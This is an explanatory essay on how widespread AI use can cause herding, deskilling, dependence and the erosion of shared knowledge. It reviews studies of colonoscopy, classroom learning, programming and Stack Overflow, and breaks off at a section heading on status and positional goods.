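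A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady estimated that funds with $60 to $90 billion in shares were using portfolio insurance. The market fell about 10% in the three trading days before Monday, 19 October 1987. Under their models, the funds should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion, so they started Monday with a backlog. Other traders expected these sales and tried to sell first. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% that day.

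Each fund had followed a prudent rule that correctly assumed its own sales would not move the market, but the funds' combined sales did. Still, portfolio insurance can't explain the whole crash. The insurers accounted for only about a tenth of the shares sold on the New York Stock Exchange that Monday, though they also sold heavily in the futures market. Share prices collapsed that month even in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance, and some of those markets fell further than the American one.

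Financial supervisors now worry that AI could bring back this kind of selling. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, amplifying a shock. It also warned that a flaw in a widely used model could cause many firms to misjudge the same risk. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, drew attention to financial firms' reliance on a small number of AI suppliers. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests for an AI-driven market shock. None of these warnings identified a crash that AI had already caused.

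### A freight market that spread out the herd

In 1987 falling prices made funds sell more. In many markets, though, prices drive people away from whatever is crowded. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, who also ran the experiment with fifty agents and two roads, tested this in a simulated freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026). Each of fifty language-model agents had one load a day for thirty days and chose a haulage company for it from a list of twenty.

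Each agent named three carriers in order of preference, and the load went to the first with room. Carriers raised their prices when they had to turn loads away and lowered them when they had space. Customer reviews accumulated over time, and some carriers started with none.

On the first day, the agents mostly chose the same few carriers. Given the same set of carriers, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the same one most often, and it received up to 76% of requests. In the standard set-up, the three most popular carriers together received 79% of first choices on average.

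The favourite soon ran out of room and raised its prices. In one run, its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12% over the month. Agents whose loads it had rejected, or who wanted something cheaper, tried carriers without reviews, and those carriers earned ratings close to their true quality. By the end, the three most popular carriers had about 42% of first choices, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the favourite lost its position later but ended with a similar share, so limited capacity caused most of its decline.

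This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight and halved the shippers' gain from each load. Some markets also stayed concentrated around one carrier. The simulation leaves out one reason to choose a carrier carefully, because unreliable carriers got worse reviews but still delivered every load they accepted.

Ezaki and colleagues then tried to prevent the crowding instead of waiting for prices to undo it. Splitting the shippers among three companies' models had no clear effect, which is unsurprising because all three models favoured the same carrier. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity, updated as other shippers booked, cut concentration by about a third and doubled the shippers' gain. That improvement didn't come entirely at the carriers' expense, because more loads were matched with trucks.

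## How does help with single tasks turn into dependence?

A shipper who dislikes an algorithm's choices can go back to picking haulage companies by hand, as long as someone in the office still knows how. People become dependent on a system when it is hard to do without because they have lost the skills, alternatives or procedures they would need. Each use of the system may have been sensible, just as each car trip was in Ithaca.

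Going without a useful tool always means losing its benefit, so that loss alone doesn't show dependence. Imagine a clinic that saw 20 patients a day before it bought an AI system to write notes and order tests. It now sees 30, but only 14 on days when the system fails. Of the 16 fewer patients it sees on those days, ten are the extra patients the system had made possible. The other six reflect dependence, because the clinic now works worse without the system than it did before buying it.

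Lost skill could explain some of those six, if the doctors have become slower at writing notes. A researcher can measure this by testing people without the tool and comparing their results with their own earlier ones or with those of similar people who never used it. The clinic may also have lost alternatives, perhaps because the agency that used to supply typists has closed. A researcher can measure that by finding out how long a replacement would take to arrange and what it would cost. Or the clinic may have rebuilt its procedures around the tool, so the laboratory accepts only requests in the system's format. Switching the system off for a day would show which jobs stop even though the staff know how to do them.

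Most of the experiments so far have measured skill.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare how the same doctors worked without it before and after they had got used to it.

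Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before.

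On days with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A hospital that compared those days with the days without AI would conclude that the system had raised detection by about three percentage points. But even with the AI on, detection was three points lower than in the centres' earlier record, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń's team suggests that some trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

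The centres also became much busier after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022. The suspension let them take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that hurried or tired doctors could have missed more growths. Osmani also doubts that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. The study didn't record how long doctors spent looking, which could have helped settle the matter.

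A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
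|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may look less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover once they no longer have it. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on.

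Still, the Norwegian trial can't rule out a moderate loss. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a detection rate after AI of about 23% to 31%. It also excluded polyps under 5 mm, and the less experienced doctors had a year or more of extra practice by the end, which could have hidden some decline. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a signal that needs better studies.

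### Learning with the answer at hand

The endoscopists already had their skills when AI was introduced, but beginners who use it may never acquire them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. During maths practice, some classes used a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some used a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

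Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the book-only classes in practice but 17% worse in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. The pupils who used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less.

Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked people to learn Trio, a software library for running several tasks at once. The 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who used the Python language every week, and none knew Trio (InfoQ, 2026). Half had an AI assistant for two coding tasks, and everyone then took a quiz. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap in questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance, so on average they learned less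 for almost no gain in speed.

People who handed the whole task to the assistant learned least, while some who used it but kept thinking about the code did well on the quiz. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the more engaged users may already have been better learners. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure the effects of a year of such work.

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which people first built software with AI and later had to maintain it without AI. Those who had used AI freely failed 77% of the maintenance tasks, compared with 39% for those whose AI came with scaffolding, meaning supports that keep the learner involved. Both groups had been equally productive while building, so a manager looking at output would have seen no difference.

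Unlike the staff of the imaginary clinic, the customer-support agents studied in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) became better at working without AI. The study covered about 5,000 agents whose employer introduced an AI system that suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the system resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and novices gained most. When the system occasionally went down, agents still finished chats faster than they had before they ever used it. This gain was larger for those who had used the system longer and followed its suggestions more closely.

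The support agents probably learned because the suggestions worked as model answers. An agent saw a good reply, decided whether to send it, and watched how the customer responded, and similar problems kept coming up. A pupil who copies a solution, by contrast, skips the step that the exam will test. But the outages showed only how fast agents handled their usual chats, not whether they could deal with a problem that neither they nor the system had met.

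### Who trains the experts?

The support agents could learn on the job because AI had not replaced them. A firm that gives its entry-level work to AI also removes the jobs in which its future experts would have learned. The fall in hiring of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI may be an early sign of this.

Suppose an accountancy firm can hire a trainee or buy software that does the same routine work, and the trainee would cost $60,000 more over three years. Once trained, she will earn her employers $150,000 more than they pay her over the rest of her career. If there is a one-in-three chance that she stays, the firm can expect only $50,000 of that. Hiring her would lose it $10,000 on average, so it buys the software. The firm's decision is correct, but employers as a whole give up $150,000 to save $60,000. If every firm reasons the same way, they will all need experienced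 accountants, but none of them will have trained any.

This problem is older than AI, and the economist Gary Becker gave a well-known answer in the 1960s. Workers can take skills that many employers want to another job, so they should be willing to pay for those skills by accepting lower wages at first. In the example, the firm would break even if the trainee took about $3,300 a year less. Cheaper AI makes this harder. If the software became so cheap that the trainee cost $120,000 more over the three years, she would have to give up more than $23,000 a year. Few people with rent to pay could manage that, and minimum wage laws might forbid it.

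In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models how automating early-career work affects later generations. Novices pick up tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that manuals leave out, by working with experts on early-career tasks, and later pass it on to new novices. When firms automate those tasks, output rises immediately, but the next generation of experts knows less and has less to teach. Ide shows that competing firms automate more early-career work than is best for society. In some cases, better automation leaves people worse off in the long run.

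Ide roughly estimates that automating entry-level work with AI could lower the yearly growth of American output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points. After thirty years, output per person would be about 1.5% to 10% lower than without the automation. AI assistants could make up for part of the loss by helping people who never learned the skills, but they would also give juniors less reason to learn them.

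The size of the loss depends on how much people learn from entry-level work and whether they could learn it another way. Novices at the support company improved faster with AI, which suggests that AI could shorten an apprenticeship as well as replace one. A firm could also set aside tasks for practice, but it would pay for that practice and might lose the trained worker to a rival, so it would face a problem similar to the accountancy firm's.

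### Picking up habits from other people

The discussion so far has treated each person or firm as deciding alone. But people also copy their colleagues and compete with them, and three papers from 2026 model how this could spread dependence through a population. All three are theory or simulation, with no data on real users.

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila describes how careful people in a dilemma like Ana and Ben's come under pressure to stop checking when they are in the minority, because they look slow next to colleagues who accept whatever the AI produces. Hila calls this delegation lock-in. In the paper's formula, the payoff from delegating is the quality of the work divided by the effort it takes, plus a benefit that grows with the number of people who delegate.

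Putting numbers into the formula shows how this can trap people. Suppose delegating takes one unit of effort, and the quality of the work is 0.9 when hardly anyone delegates but 0.6 when everyone does, because errors spread and fewer people can spot them. If working the same way as everyone else is worth 0.5, the payoff from delegating rises from 0.9 to 1.1 as delegation spreads, even though the work becomes a third worse. This outcome isn't certain even in theory. Hila also describes a stable mixture in which a minority keeps checking, and a third outcome in which institutions require people to disclose their use of AI and show where their information came from.

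*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates this process. Four hundred simulated people face a hundred tasks, one after another. For each task, a person can work alone, accept the AI's answer or check it. People who check learn how good the AI is, while those who don't overestimate it. Biswas then lets people see what their neighbours do, and makes accepting answers unchecked more attractive when many neighbours did so in the last round.

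When the AI was poor and the tasks were hard, people without this social pull checked its answers in 29% of cases. As Biswas strengthened the pull, checking fell to 0.2%. Letting people learn from one another's experience with the AI didn't have this effect alone. Their opinions of the AI converged, but on average they relied on it wrongly about as much as before.

Only some versions of the model have a tipping point beyond which a group suddenly stops checking. Biswas first reduces the problem to one equation, in which people either skip the check or take care. Suppose taking care is worth 0.3 more than skipping, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1, and seeing everyone else skip makes skipping worth 0.6 more. If half the group skips, skipping becomes worth 0.3 more, which exactly cancels the advantage of care. If slightly more than half skip, the share who skip rises to about 93%,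 and if slightly fewer than half skip, it falls to about 7%, so two nearly identical offices could end up with opposite habits.

In the full simulation, where people differ and their trust changes, that didn't happen. Groups that started out trusting the AI ended up in the same state as groups that started out wary, and checking declined smoothly as the pull grew stronger. Biswas therefore expects overreliance in real workplaces to build up gradually, which would make it harder to notice.

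Biswas also tried several remedies in a population where the pull was moderate. The last column shows how much people lost, on average, compared with making the best choice each time.

| | Tasks in which people checked the AI | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking made cheaper | 12% | 0.24 |
| Pull of unchecked use weakened | 17% | 0.20 |
| Other people's checking made visible | 100% | 0.07 |

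Making checking easier did little because colleagues still made skipping it look normal. The last row comes from a very strong setting, and weaker versions restored only some of the checking. Biswas chose the model's numbers to study how it behaves, not from workplace data, so the model can't predict how well a company's dashboard of who checked what would work.

Meng's *Cognitive Debt* looks at what society loses. When enough people can spot mistakes in AI output, everyone benefits, including those who can't. Suppose a software library has 1,000 users, each with a 0.5% chance of noticing a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of them notices it is more than 99%. If each user's chance drops to 0.05% because most now let AI read the code, the chance that anyone notices is only 39%. Each user would hardly miss their own small chance of finding the flaw, but the group has lost most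 of its protection.

Meng's model also explains why people might not see the danger coming. They judge the risk of a serious AI failure by how often one has happened. If they start with an estimate of 30% a year and lower it by a tenth of its value after each year without a failure, it will fall to about 10% after ten years. Meanwhile they have used AI more and practised less, so a failure has become more likely and would do more damage. After a failure, workers who must keep up their output may patch the damage with still more AI, because they no longer have the skill to repair it themselves.

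Much of this follows from Meng's assumptions, including that once AI use is heavy, the gap between what people produce and what they understand grows faster than practice can close it. Meng also acknowledges that people who understood how the risk builds up wouldn't necessarily be reassured by years without trouble. No one has yet measured how well a society can check AI output, or whether that ability is falling.

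### When does lost skill matter?

People often give up skills without harm. Few engineers can use a slide rule, but a calculator is better and nearly always at hand. If AI is also better and always available, it may not matter that people can no longer do the work themselves.

For colonoscopy, this argument depends on how much AI raises detection and how often it is used. Budzyń's team cites a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points, which would take a hospital from 28.4% to 36.5%. If its doctors' unaided detection then fell to 22.4%, as in Poland, the hospital's overall rate would still be higher than before as long as the AI was on for more than about 43% of patients. If it was on for 99% of them, the lost skill would barely lower the overall rate. But the Polish centres detected adenomas in only 25.3% of patients with the AI on. If that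 figure is typical, they would have done better without the system even if it never broke down.

The case for AI is stronger elsewhere in medicine. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. In a smaller trial on difficult diagnoses, doctors scored 74% without access to GPT-4, now an old model, and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In cases like these, patients would gain if doctors deferred to the machine more often.

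Lost skill matters when the tool is unavailable. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives cyber-attacks and compromised hospital computers as examples. Italy lost access to ChatGPT overnight in spring 2023, when its data protection authority ordered a halt to the service. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, first found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, halved for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to get around the block rose. In a later version of the paper, covering more than 36,000 programmers, they found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got slower at routine work.

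The Italian ban provides little evidence about dependence, because ChatGPT was only four months old and programmers had not had time to forget much. The support agents had used their system for longer and kept their gains during outages, but those outages were short. No published study seems to have followed an organisation through a long outage after years of heavy use, by which time it might also have lost its alternatives and old procedures.

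Skill also matters when a problem is new. In a theoretical paper, *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, Battu (2026) models the ability to handle unfamiliar problems as a stock that people maintain by working things out for themselves. While the work stays familiar, this ability can decline without reducing anyone's output, much as the airline pilots' weak navigation stayed hidden until they lost the computer.

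In Battu's model, once the stock has fallen far enough, it keeps shrinking even if people stop using AI, because too few mentors and good habits remain to rebuild it. With the numbers in Battu's own example, this happens only when the stock is below about 5% of its maximum. Above that level, it recovers once people go back to working things out. In the model, AI that offers competing explanations, or asks for a diagnosis before giving its own, would increase the stock, which fits the difference between the Turkish school's two chatbots.

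Someone also has to supervise the tool, and making it more reliable does not fully solve that problem, as Bainbridge argued about factory operators. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind at finding errors in code, a skill people need to check code written by AI. Sánchez reports that people who read medical scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and that even doctors trained in how AI works followed its bad advice.

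Having a second AI check the work would help if the two made different mistakes, but Kim and colleagues found that better models tend to share more of their mistakes. A person with the skill to check is more likely to catch an error that all the models share, but a firm can't hire such a person if nobody has trained one.

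## Can good individual answers wear down the knowledge everyone shares?

When a programmer solved a problem and posted the answer on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, anyone who later had the same problem could find it. When an AI assistant solves the problem, the answer usually stays in one person's chat. The programmer gets help faster and is better off. But posted answers also added to a shared knowledge stock, the general knowledge that a community gains from its members' learning and that all of them use. That stock can shrink even if nobody's own skills decline.

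### How knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model when this loss could outweigh the benefit of better answers. In their model, every decision depends on both general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease works and what is wrong with this patient. The two are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. They assume an extreme case, in which specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

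Learning produces both specific and general knowledge. A doctor who studies a difficult case finds out about the patient and also learns a little about the disease, which other doctors can use later. But the doctor is rewarded for treating the patient, and one person's contribution to medicine is too small to affect their own results. They therefore ignore it, which makes it an externality. When AI advice supplies the knowledge about the patient directly, the doctor has less reason to study the case and so contributes less to medicine.

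General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear, so the stock shrinks unless people keep adding to it. A smaller stock makes specific knowledge less useful, so people gain less from learning and put even less effort into it.

This decline reinforces itself if people cut their effort sharply enough when the reward falls. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, and the threshold here is 4. With an elasticity of 6, a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 6%. Once the stock is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to the square of the stock, so halving the stock cuts the effort needed to a quarter. The effort people choose is proportional to the stock raised to half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, halving the stock halves their effort, which is more than enough to maintain it, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of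 6, halving the stock cuts their effort to an eighth, which is too little, so the stock shrinks further.

Above that line, a community can have two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, and a tipping point between them. More accurate AI lowers the level of knowledge in the better state and raises the tipping point until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, the better state disappears, and the community loses its general knowledge however much it had at the start.

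The next table shows solutions to the model's equations for a hypothetical community of a million people with an elasticity of 6. In this community, general knowledge can be right at most 95% of the time, and someone who gets no advice and makes no effort gets the specific part right 52% of the time. The last column shows how good general knowledge must be at the start for the community to reach the better state.

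| | Specific part right | General part right | Both right | Tipping point for the general part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 59% | 95% | 56% | near 0% |
| **AI advice, increasingly accurate** | 78% | 95% | 74% | 3% |
| | 84% | 95% | 80% | 9% |
| | 87% | 93% | 81% | 16% |
| | 89% | 89% | 79% | 28% |
| | 90% | 78% | 70% | 47% |
| | 91% | 0% | 0% | no better state |

When the advice is right 78% of the time, people make less than 1% of the effort they made without AI, but a million of them contribute, so general knowledge hardly suffers. Success peaks when the advice is right about 87% of the time, then falls as accuracy rises further, and then drops to zero. Yet anyone offered 91% accuracy instead of 87% would be right to take it, because their own choice doesn't affect general knowledge.

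Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, complain that social media turned this result into the claim that more accurate AI is always worse. In the table, advice of any accuracy up to 90% leaves people better off than no AI. But they go too far in suggesting that a lower elasticity makes the problem disappear. With an elasticity below 4 there is no trap, but in the original model more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, and welfare still falls once accuracy passes some point. That point depends on numbers that nobody has estimated.

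Better sharing of what people learn always helps in this model. With 100,000 people instead of a million, the better state would disappear when the advice was right about 86% of the time. The protection grows slowly with the community's size, because the threshold rises only with the logarithm of that size. AI might also improve sharing by collecting and summarising what people know. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this and find that general knowledge still runs out as the advice becomes ever more accurate, unless sharing improves fast enough to keep up.

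### Have people stopped sharing what they learn?

Stack Overflow provides the most detailed evidence. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared posts there with posts on four similar sites where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. Two serve programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT is officially unavailable. The other two cover university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at when it launched in November 2022.

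Over the next six months, Stack Overflow had on average 15% fewer posts than the comparison implied, and by the end of April 2023 the gap was about 25%. The votes that posts received didn't change, and experienced and inexperienced users both posted less, so people were not just taking their worst questions elsewhere.

New questions on Stack Overflow have since almost stopped. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports 969 in September 2026, down from 109,120 in the month ChatGPT launched and 207,169 at the peak in March 2014. The monthly number had therefore fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT launched, and Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports that many users blame hostile moderators. But if questions had kept falling at that pace, about 7% a year, the site would still get around 80,000 a month.

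Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied which questions disappeared first. They tested an AI model against human graders, then had it grade a sample of questions about the programming language Python. Before ChatGPT, a third of the questions were basic and 15% were advanced. Three years later, fewer than 7% were basic and 54% were advanced. The questions also shifted from topics that people had already discussed a lot to obscure ones.

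This could be good news, since the site already answers most easy questions and a repeated question adds little. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists. But beginners lose a place to start, and the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share of the total grows. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions would have dropped from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200.

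The company behind the site disagrees that anything has been lost. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes its reply that critics confuse a change in how people get knowledge "with the disappearance of the knowledge". The company points out that its archive still trains AI models and that developers come to the site to check AI's answers. This is true of existing knowledge, but the collapse model is about new contributions, some of which may also have moved out of public view. People now describe new problems to AI companies in private chats, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that only those companies will be able to learn from them.

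The evidence from other sites is more mixed. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write with articles that didn't. Among new and popular articles, views and edits fell more for those that resembled ChatGPT's writing. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar also worked on this study, so it isn't fully independent of the theory it supports.

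*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities. That rise could be chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Tests for AI-generated text found too little of it to hide a fall as large as earlier research had reported for Reddit, though the margin was narrow.

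They also repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, and found "effects" as large as those in published studies. Communities for idle curiosity, for example, shrank by 18% after the launch, but they had been shrinking at that rate for years. A before-and-after comparison can therefore mistake an existing trend for an effect of ChatGPT. An existing trend can't explain what happened to Stack Overflow, where the decline became many times faster, but the results do suggest that people with a legal problem may not behave as programmers did. They may still prefer, for example, to ask a tenant how a landlord behaves.

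Programmers' work has also become less connected to public discussion. *Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) followed about 38,000 freelance developers on GitHub, where programmers can review and comment on one another's code. Developers used to review and comment more in the quarters when they produced more. After mid-2022, this link weakened by about 44%, and in a small survey it weakened more among heavy AI users. It also weakened more for requests for information and help with faults than for first contacts with strangers. The weaker link doesn't show that developers contributed less overall.

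A community can lose its purpose because its work has become easy. For years, volunteers painstakingly reconstructed the source code of finished video games, and many shared their progress on decomp.dev. By October 2026, hobbyists with AI could do this work far faster. According to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026), the site announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. The supply of rebuilt games may well have grown, but the volunteers lost a reason to work on them together, and with it a place where newcomers could learn from experts.

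### Better singly, more alike together

A shared stock of knowledge can also lose variety. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Readers who didn't know which were which rated the stories in the five-idea group about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than those by people working alone. The less creative writers improved most with AI ideas. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another than those written without them.

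A magazine that prints ten stories may therefore not want the AI's help, even though a magazine that prints one should welcome it. Each writer gains from using the AI, but readers have to read the same idea again. The writers in the experiment all used the same AI model and saw at most five ideas, so people who use several tools or argue with the suggestions might produce more varied work.

A similar pattern appears in science, on a much larger scale. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Yet research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and the papers that built on it engaged 22% less with one another. AI works best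 where data are plentiful, so it drew researchers toward well-studied subjects.

Most of the AI in those papers was older machine learning, not chatbots, and the scientists who adopted it may have been more productive even without it. A narrower focus can also be right for a while if a new tool has made certain problems solvable. The harm would come from questions that nobody works on because each researcher has a more promising one to pursue.

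AI can also narrow the range of what people believe. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. It builds on the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average their own opinions with those of others. Suppose three people make equally good estimates of 16, 10 and 10, so the best guess is the average, 12. An AI gives half its weight to the first person, perhaps because they write more, and reports 13. If everyone repeatedly moves halfway toward the AI's answer and the AI learns from their new beliefs each time, it will keep reporting 13. Eventually all three people will believe 13, and there will be no disagreement left to reveal the mistake.

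The paper's main result is that if the AI learns too quickly from the beliefs it has influenced, no choice of weights reliably improves what people learn across a wide range of situations. If it learns slowly enough, some weights do. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data always help, and replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

### Can anything else replenish the stock?

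The collapse model depends above all on an elasticity that nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely. Doctors and lawyers have licences, reputations and legal liability to keep them learning, whereas someone who only wants a working spreadsheet may stop as soon as AI can produce one. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about compulsory medical training. Kallel and El Louadi suggest tracking public contributions as different firms introduce AI at different times, but they admit that this would measure contributions rather than learning, and that some contributions would have moved to places researchers can't see.

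People might also keep sharing what they know even when they learn less. The original paper shows that if contributions fall more slowly than effort, a trap requires a higher elasticity. For example, if cutting effort to a hundredth cuts contributions only to a tenth, the required elasticity rises from 4 to 8. AI could help people keep sharing by turning a private fix into a clear public note, which many people never had time to write.

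Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model has only two fixed kinds of knowledge, so it counts what AI erodes but not new skills, such as judging when an AI's answer is wrong. People have worried about lost knowledge since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and each time they adapted. Kallel and El Louadi concede that AI may be different, because writing stored people's reasoning while AI can do the reasoning for them.

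In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same age and learns only for immediate reward. Real communities have older people who teach, set standards and preserve knowledge because they care about those who come after them, a motive that AI advice doesn't remove. Robbins compares these older people to grandmothers, whom some anthropologists credit with the evolution of long human lives, and argues that even a few of them would eliminate the state in which general knowledge is zero.

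The numbers in the table support this more strongly than Robbins claims. Suppose 100 of the million people keep learning and sharing as much as everyone did before AI. With advice that is right 91% of the time, general knowledge would be right about 92% of the time instead of never, and people would get both parts right 83% of the time, better than the table's peak. The example is generous because it assumes every contribution reaches a million people for free. Even so, a modest number of paid experts might protect a large community better than changing everyone's habits would.

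But the 100 contributors would protect general knowledge only as long as the community kept training new ones, and firms have less reason to train them once AI takes over junior work.

AI could also add to general knowledge, which the basic model rules out. It did so in mathematics in 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's Claude model of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An AI system also helped find a counterexample to the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in algebra, and the mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick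 to verify.

Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create real knowledge where a machine can check the result, as in games and formal proofs, and an extension to their model adds a steady flow of it to the shared stock. The state with no general knowledge then disappears. More accurate advice still lowers the stock for any fixed flow. But if the improvements that make advice more accurate also help AI make discoveries, the flow could grow and the stock could rise.

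A correct proof also isn't automatically one people can learn from. The Riemann proof first appeared as 17 million lines of code, and a 76,000-line version followed within a week. Other mathematicians can build on the result right away, but they will learn new methods from it only if someone works out and explains why the proof succeeds. The collapse model is about this kind of effort.

Programming is closer to mathematics than to medicine in this respect, because a computer can run code to test whether it works. AI models became far better at programming as Stack Overflow lost most of its activity, which is hard to reconcile with a damaging shortage of knowledge. But the models may still be relying on what people wrote before 2022. As KIberblick notes, people now write few public questions and answers about new software, and it isn't clear whether documentation and code alone can make up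 for that. The problem is harder in medicine, because it can take years to show that a treatment is wrong, and an AI can't test a treatment by running it.

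## How does widespread use change whose work and judgement is valued?

People who answered hard questions on Stack Overflow earned a reputation for knowing things. When anyone can get a competent answer from AI, being able to give one no longer sets a person apart, so those people lose status. Unlike income, status can't rise for everyone at once. If AI lets everyone in an office do 30% more work, their employer could pay all of them more, but nobody can move up the ranking unless someone else moves down.

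In his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value to one person depends on how many other people have them. A degree, for example, does less to get someone a job when most other applicants have one too. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which one person can see better by standing on tiptoe, but nobody sees better if everyone does it.

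The economist Robert Frank argued in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that people care mostly about their rank among those around them, such as colleagues and neighbours. Someone who moves up pushes others down and ignores the harm to them. This externality leads people to put more time and money into pursuing rank than is good for them as a group. But people can also choose which group they belong to. Someone who ranks low in one firm can leave for another, so an employer may have to pay its lowest-ranked staff extra to keep them.

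### When everyone can write a good application

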